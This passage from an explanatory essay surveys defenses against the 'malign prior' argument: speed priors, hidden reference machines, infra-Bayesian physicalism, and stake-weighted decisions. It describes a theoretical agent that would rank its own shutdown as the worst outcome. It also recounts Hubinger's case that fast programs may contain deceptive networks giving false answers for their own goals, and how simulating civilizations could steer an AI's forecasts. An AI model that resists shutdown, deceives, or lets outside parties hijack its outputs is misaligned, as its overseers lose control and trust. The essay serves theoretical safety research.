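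This criticism removes the claim to universality, but the bound still holds for predictors that people can build. For the computable version that the commenters discussed, the total loss exceeds that of any program within its limits by at most about that program's length in bits. A mixture of a million forecasting programs with equal starting weights loses at most 20 bits more than the best of them. It can lose all 20 extra bits on one prediction if the other 999,999 programs agree with the best one until then and are all wrong together.

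## What would remove the influence?

Error bounds limit an inductor's total loss but not its loss on the one forecast that a government acts on, so the government needs some other protection. People have proposed changing the programs' weights, changing what a hypothesis must contain, and keeping the forecast as it is but acting on it differently.

### Charging programs for time

The universal prior ignores running time, which is why a short program can compute a whole world until somebody in it writes down a camera's record. Schmidhuber's *speed prior* removes this freedom. As Xu describes it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps then has a weight of

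2^(−(ℓ + log2 t)) = 2^(−ℓ)/t,

so doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of code.

If a civilization takes 2^300 steps to evolve, simulate other worlds and write out a record, its program loses 300 bits. Xu thinks faster programs might then outweigh it, unless some world produces reasoners very quickly.

Like a fixed limit on steps, though, the penalty also applies to the intended hypothesis. If that hypothesis needs 2^290 steps, the manipulators lose only ten bits relative to it, so a 20-bit lead shrinks to ten. To cancel a 40-bit lead, the manipulators' program would have to take about a trillion times as many steps as the intended hypothesis. The penalty mostly helps programs that predict the camera's output by quick rules of thumb, without simulating a world. Such a program running for 2^60 steps could be 230 bits longer than the intended hypothesis and still have the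 same weight.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that fast programs are safe either. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, as Xu summarizes it, he argues that a fast program can run other programs that are slower than they need to be. Suppose the quickest way to classify some pictures is to search for a neural network that can do it and then run that network. Finding a network that works takes a million steps, and running it takes 1,000. Finding one that runs in 500 steps takes two million. The speed prior favors the first option because its total is about half as long, although its network takes 500 more steps than necessary. Such a network could use the extra steps to work out when a false answer would serve some goal of its own.

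This argument assumes that searching for a method is the fastest way to do the task, which won't be true of every task. It also concerns learned algorithms with goals of their own, not Christiano's manipulators. The speed prior would probably remove most of the manipulators Christiano had in mind, but it would also remove the true physics. The speed prior isn't meant to help an inductor reason about itself.

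### Hiding the reference machine

Xu guesses that reasoners save 20 to 30 bits by serving only inductors whose reference machine makes the reasoners' own world simple. To remove this saving, Xu considers using very precise historical data to choose the machine, such as the last digit of every share price on a certain day. A civilization that can't reconstruct those digits doesn't know whether the machine makes its world simple, and may decide that this inductor isn't worth serving.

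The number of machines limits how much influence the draw can remove. Suppose there are 1,024 machines and a civilization is simple on only one. To reach the inductors that draw its machine, it has to serve 1,024 times as many inductors, so it loses ten bits. Removing 20 to 30 bits would require between a million and a billion machines. Ordinary physics would also need a fairly short program on each of them, or the draw would hurt the intended hypothesis too.

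Xu points out that the proposal assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in worlds with a lot of computing power. In any case, manipulators have no weight until they reproduce the camera's record bit for bit, and a simulation good enough to do that might already contain the share prices.

The proposal also assumes that civilizations can't coordinate. If each of the 1,024 machines favors a different civilization, and every civilization writes its own message, each civilization has about one chance in a thousand of controlling the forecast. But if they can all work out the same compromise message through acausal trade, that message controls the forecast whichever machine is chosen.

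Even if both assumptions hold, manipulators lose only the saving that depends on the machine. They still save bits by skipping every place without an observer, and this saving may be larger.

### Dropping the pointer

Kosoy traces the manipulators' advantage to the pointer, so she proposes a kind of agent that doesn't need one. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which she published with Appel in late 2021, presents the theory. A physicalist agent's hypothesis describes a world without specifying where the agent's data come from. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the world runs it. The agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

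An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and judges each policy by the worst case in the set. It needs this because it has to treat the results of computations, including its own program's, as uncertain.

In a 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave an example of how to tell whether a world runs a program. An agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It takes its own program with "red room" as the input and supposes first that the output is "lift the left hand", then that it is "lift the right hand". If the hypothesis describes the same physical world either way, nothing in that world depends on the output, and the agent can't conclude that the program is running on that input. If the two worlds are completely different, the program is running, and the hypothesis predicts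 a red room. If the descriptions partly overlap, the program is running with some probability. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the *bridge transform*.

*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) applies the same test to arithmetic. If a description of the physical world is consistent with 7 × 9 being 16 and also with it being 42, then nobody in that world has typed "7 × 9" into a working calculator or set out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

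Kosoy told Filan that manipulators might make their hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one by writing their record into something like electron spins, which take far fewer bits to point to than a camera's pixels. Their hypothesis would then be 2^100 times as likely. The difference comes entirely from the pointer, so it disappears if neither hypothesis has one. Extra copies of the agent don't help manipulators either. For a physicalist agent, a world either runs the program on a given input or doesn't, so Dai's trillion replicas count the same as one. The computer with thick wires is no longer a puzzle for the same reason.

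The change also affects hypotheses about special moments. Kosoy imagines that somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. An ordinary inductor should give serious weight to the idea that the fine-structure constant (a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes when every pixel goes black. "Every pixel is black" is a short description of its data, so the exception adds only a few bits to the hypothesis. A physicalist agent would give the exception almost no weight, because stating it in terms of particles would require a long description of one particular camera. The short descriptions of such exceptions are part of why an ordinary inductor would readily give weight to the hypothesis that simulators will interfere at a moment important to it.

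Kosoy and Appel claim that the malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely, not that manipulation becomes impossible. A simple world whose inhabitants simulate the agent does run the agent's program, and its laws might still be shorter than ours. But they claim that the change in likelihood should allow a defense by "consensus". Under one such rule, the agent would act only if all hypotheses above a certain share of the weight agreed, and would otherwise ask for help. If the true hypothesis is ten bits behind the leading one, it has about 0.1 percent of the weight, so a threshold of 0.01 percent includes it. If it is 100 bits behind, the threshold has to be lower than 2^(−100), and then some hypothesis would nearly always disagree and the agent would hardly ever act.

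In the discussion under Xu's post, Kosoy gave a similar answer to a reader who wanted an AI to stop and consult its supervisor whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy argued that the AI would always be paused if every tiny conflict stopped it, but that if it tolerated small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would dominate, because an AI that still needs a pointer considers them astronomically more likely.

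### What physicalism costs

In the original theory, an agent can never be sure that a program is *not* running, because a finer description of the world might reveal that it is. Since the agent judges policies by the worst case, it gains nothing by trying to prevent a computation. It can therefore want more programs to run but never fewer, even if one of them amounts to a person in agony. A selfish agent has to rank its own death as the worst outcome, which is a problem because people may want to switch it off.

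In a review posted under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She also reported little progress on the open problems.

*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* proposes a different bridge transform, built from the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running. An agent that uses it can believe that a program isn't running and can want to keep it that way. Under the original transform, a more detailed description of the world always gives the agent more precise beliefs about what is running. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 and noted that it would break this useful property, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn. The newer proposal seems to have this drawback, though it may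 still be worth adopting.

Physicalism addresses both self-reference and manipulators. It offers an explanation of why the manipulators' advantage should shrink, but nobody has proved that a physicalist agent resists them. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree about whether they are in a simulation, because none of them would privilege its own point of view. That would rule out the disagreement between Matolcsi's oracle and the farmer.

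An ordinary inductor can't easily add physicalism as one more hypothesis, because the hypothesis would have to contain the agent's own source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code.

### Predictors that predict themselves

Other researchers have put universal predictors inside the worlds they predict, for reasons unrelated to manipulators. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) do this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to get learning agents to cooperate. Their agents assign probabilities to their own future actions as well as to their observations, and each hypothesis is a universe that contains the agent.

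Suppose two copies of such an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Each copy treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. It expects the other copy to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates.

Agents that predict each other face an endless regress, because each must predict what the other predicts about it. Meulemans and colleagues stop the regress with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. It may answer at random if any definite answer would be false. This resolves the case of the lamp that always shows whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. The lamp has to consult the oracle to find out which bit that is, gets a random answer, and shows a random bit, so a forecast of one half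 is correct.

This solves the problem of self-reference, but the prior still favors short descriptions. Each hypothesis also still has to yield one particular agent's history, so the bits needed to single out that agent presumably remain. The oracle might even help manipulators, because civilizations with one could reason about each other and coordinate much more easily.

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way to make AIXI part of its world. Their "joint AIXI" uses the universal prior to predict a single string in which its actions and observations alternate. They test it in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses a 0 or a 1 and the world repeats it back. A person would see the pattern after a few tries, but Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of choices, the probability the predictor gives to the whole run of correct echoes falls toward zero.

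Rescaling the predictions so that they always add up to 1 fixes this. The predictor then eventually learns any deterministic environment of this kind, whatever the actions are. Whether it also learns environments that involve chance is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter call the bad sequences adversarial because they assume the worst possible actions, not because a reasoner chooses them. They also leave open whether joint AIXI would ever act this way. Their results are about self-reference and don't bear on who controls the prior.

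### Counting what is at stake

Someone might accept the inductor's forecast and still refuse to act on it. Matolcsi suggests that the people who consulted the oracle about the alien war should weight each possibility by how much depends on their decision. A large part of a universe depends on it if they are unsimulated, but very little does if they are in a low-compute simulation of one planet.

Suppose the leaders are 99 percent confident that they are in a small simulation whose makers will reward them for giving in. Fighting secures a million planets if they are not in a simulation, and giving in secures one planet if they are.

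| Choice | Planets if unsimulated (1%) | Planets if simulated (99%) | Expected planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Give in | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |

They should fight, even though they are almost certain that giving in would bring the better visible result. The two choices would be equally good only if the unsimulated stakes were 99 times as large as the simulated ones.

Matolcsi reasons in the same way about everyday bets. While writing the post, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance that "Thanks for your work" would soon appear across the sky, just before the simulation ended. Matolcsi would still have declined a friend's offer of a $100 bet on it, because the winnings would be worthless once the simulation ended.

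This defense fails if the manipulators' lead in bits is large enough. If they are 100 bits ahead, as in Kosoy's example, the unsimulated stakes have to be about 10^30 times as large as the simulated ones, and that is more than the number of stars in the visible universe. Simulators could also promise more than one planet, and leaders who believed they would get a million should give in. Matolcsi answers that if the simulators' universe is big enough to provide such rewards, making the right decisions *in that universe* matters even more. That seems right for someone who chooses a policy for every place where the decision arises, but it won't reassure someone who expects to receive the reward.

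The defense also assumes that people care about how large the consequences are, but not where they occur. Matolcsi has no good answer for a selfish person, beyond advising them to reconsider whether selfishness makes sense when there may be many copies of them.

The table is also difficult to use in practice, because it needs separate forecasts for the simulated and unsimulated cases, and the inductor gives a single probability that mixes them. Separating the two requires knowing which programs contain manipulators, and the programs are not labeled to show this.

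Stuart Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory*, from 2011, guides choices without using the probability of being one observer rather than another. Copies who reason identically will choose identically, so each asks what would happen if all of them made a given choice. For example, Sleeping Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. At a price of x dollars, she loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should pay up to 67 cents, as if the probability of tails were 2/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay up to 50 cents, as if the probability were 1/2.

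The theory and the table favor the same choice in the war. If there are 99 simulated governments for each real one, and all of them choose alike, giving in secures 99 planets and fighting secures a million. But this calculation assumes that the 99 simulations exist. If they exist only in Adversaria, the leaders also need a weight for the possibility that Adversaria exists, and the theory doesn't supply one.

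### Refusing to give in

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests that an agent could also adopt a policy of never giving in to simulators, so that they have no reason to simulate it.

Such a policy increases M, the allowance in bits for the chance that the reasoners never make the attempt. If it deters 999 out of 1,000 civilizations that would otherwise have tried, M grows by about ten bits, and a 20-bit lead shrinks to about ten. For the policy to deter them, the civilizations must predict the agent well enough to see that it would refuse.

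An agent that chooses actions by their ordinary causal effects can still be influenced. Another commenter imagines an agent that can accurately simulate alien civilizations. The agent finds that they have provably promised to run trillions of copies of it and to reward every copy that obeys. If 99.9 percent of its copies are simulated, the agent expects its obedience to *cause* the reward, so it obeys. To refuse, it would have to consider how its policy affects whether anyone simulates it.

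The main objection is still that the agent has to rely on the prior to decide when to refuse. One participant in the discussion describes an agent going about its daily life when its world model suddenly predicts that nearly every available action will end in catastrophe. Nothing in the prediction shows that it comes from simulators. An impending nuclear meltdown might lead to exactly the same prediction, and an agent that dismissed all predictions of this kind would also ignore the meltdown.

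People could adopt a cruder rule that doesn't require diagnosing the influence, such as never handing over power irrevocably because of a forecast. This would block the manipulations most feared in this dispute, but it would also sometimes stop people from acting on a true forecast.

### Would it matter for a system that people can build?

Most people who have worked through the argument expect it to matter little in practice. Steiner thinks that the approximations people use, such as neural networks of a fixed size trained by small adjustments, aren't affected by worlds they can't simulate. He grants that a trained network might contain something with goals of its own, but he sees only a loose resemblance to Christiano's argument. Networks might develop goals because pursuing goals is a good way to solve problems. In Christiano's argument, goals are expected in any world that runs long enough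 for life to evolve, and the argument depends mainly on the enormous computing power available.

Wyeth isn't sure whether the question is purely academic or matters for AI safety. Matolcsi admits that probably none of it matters in practice, at least in the intermediate term, and thinks more mundane reasons make a truthful oracle hard to build and dangerous to rely on. One of Wyeth's readers expects the first superintelligent systems to reason by rough heuristics, as people do, and to reject such stories out of common sense. The reader expects them to commit to a formal prior only after thinking about its flaws much harder than we have.

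Kosoy disagrees. She expects the problem for any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI, and in her review under Xu's post she explicitly includes speed priors and neural networks. An AI that can't yet predict what civilizations in other universes would do is safe from them for now, but she considers it very dangerous to rely on that, because a more capable successor might be able to. Steiner's doubts about predicting such civilizations without simulating them also apply to the successor.

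The claims about trained predictors are mostly a few years old. Xu's 2020 post reports that Christiano applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks and concluded that the networks were likely to generalize catastrophically. Kosoy and Steiner made their remarks in the following two years. All of them reasoned from theory about networks much weaker than today's, and none describes an experiment. More recently, Meulemans and colleagues have suggested their self-predicting agents as a model of current AI systems, which also predict actions and observations together, but they are interested in how such systems might cooperate.

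Kosoy allows that the problem might partly resolve itself. She told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might be able to run short versions of its own code, and so might come to think like a physicalist without being designed to. She said she and her colleagues were still a little confused about this.
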